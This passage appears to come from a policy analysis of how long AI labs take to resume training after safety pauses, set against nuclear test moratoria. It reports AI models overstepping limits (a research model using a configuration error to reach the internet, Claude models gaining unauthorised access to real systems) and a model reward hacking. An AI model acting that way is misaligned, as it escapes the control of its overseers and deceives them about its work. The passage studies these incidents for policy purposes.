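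OpenAI resumed work in stages. In mid-August a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting for more secure systems, and Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment at OpenAI, said "we are very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). As with the 1968 plan for atmospheric tests, a single figure for the restart delay can hide a long gap between the first work to resume and the last.

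OpenAI's second pause was shorter. In September, the company stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It used teams of AI agents to look for other ways out, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days.

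After discovering that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic paused training for several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where its unreleased models practise. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), some environments still needed human review and others needed better monitoring software. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also describes the interruption as temporary and partial.

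These pauses lasted between 11 days and several weeks, well under the 1.72 months that Gan's example would allow after a year. But the companies chose how long to stop, and neither has published how long it took to return to full speed after deciding to resume. They also kept their chips running and their researchers on the payroll, and knew they would probably restart soon. After a pause of a year or more, customers might be using the chips and the researchers might have left. The American test organisation in the Pacific lost its planning staff within ten months of the start of the 1958 moratorium.

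In February, Anthropic noticed that a model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. It went back to a saved state, discarded three days of training and continued from there. A laboratory can therefore restart from stored files with little loss if it has kept the necessary staff and systems in place and working.

But those systems had problems too. In April the company stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, because new ones were arriving faster than it could check them and the code had become disorderly. During that month it found faults in more than 10 percent of the environments. Engineers returning to such a system after a long pause might need at least that long to make it safe to use, and in Gan's example an extra month of delay would shorten the agreement by about four months.

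From early April, Anthropic also reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while some researchers moved from model training to safeguards. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. This suggests that researchers can go back to training models after a few months of safety work at the same company, but it is weak evidence about people who have changed employers or spent several years away.

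At both companies, much of the delay came from making the work safer. OpenAI said that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring now used about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. A government that discovered a secret foreign programme could restart sooner by skipping such checks, but that would make the race more dangerous. If it raised the chance of catastrophe above the 53 percent in the earlier calculation, the government would do better not to restart.
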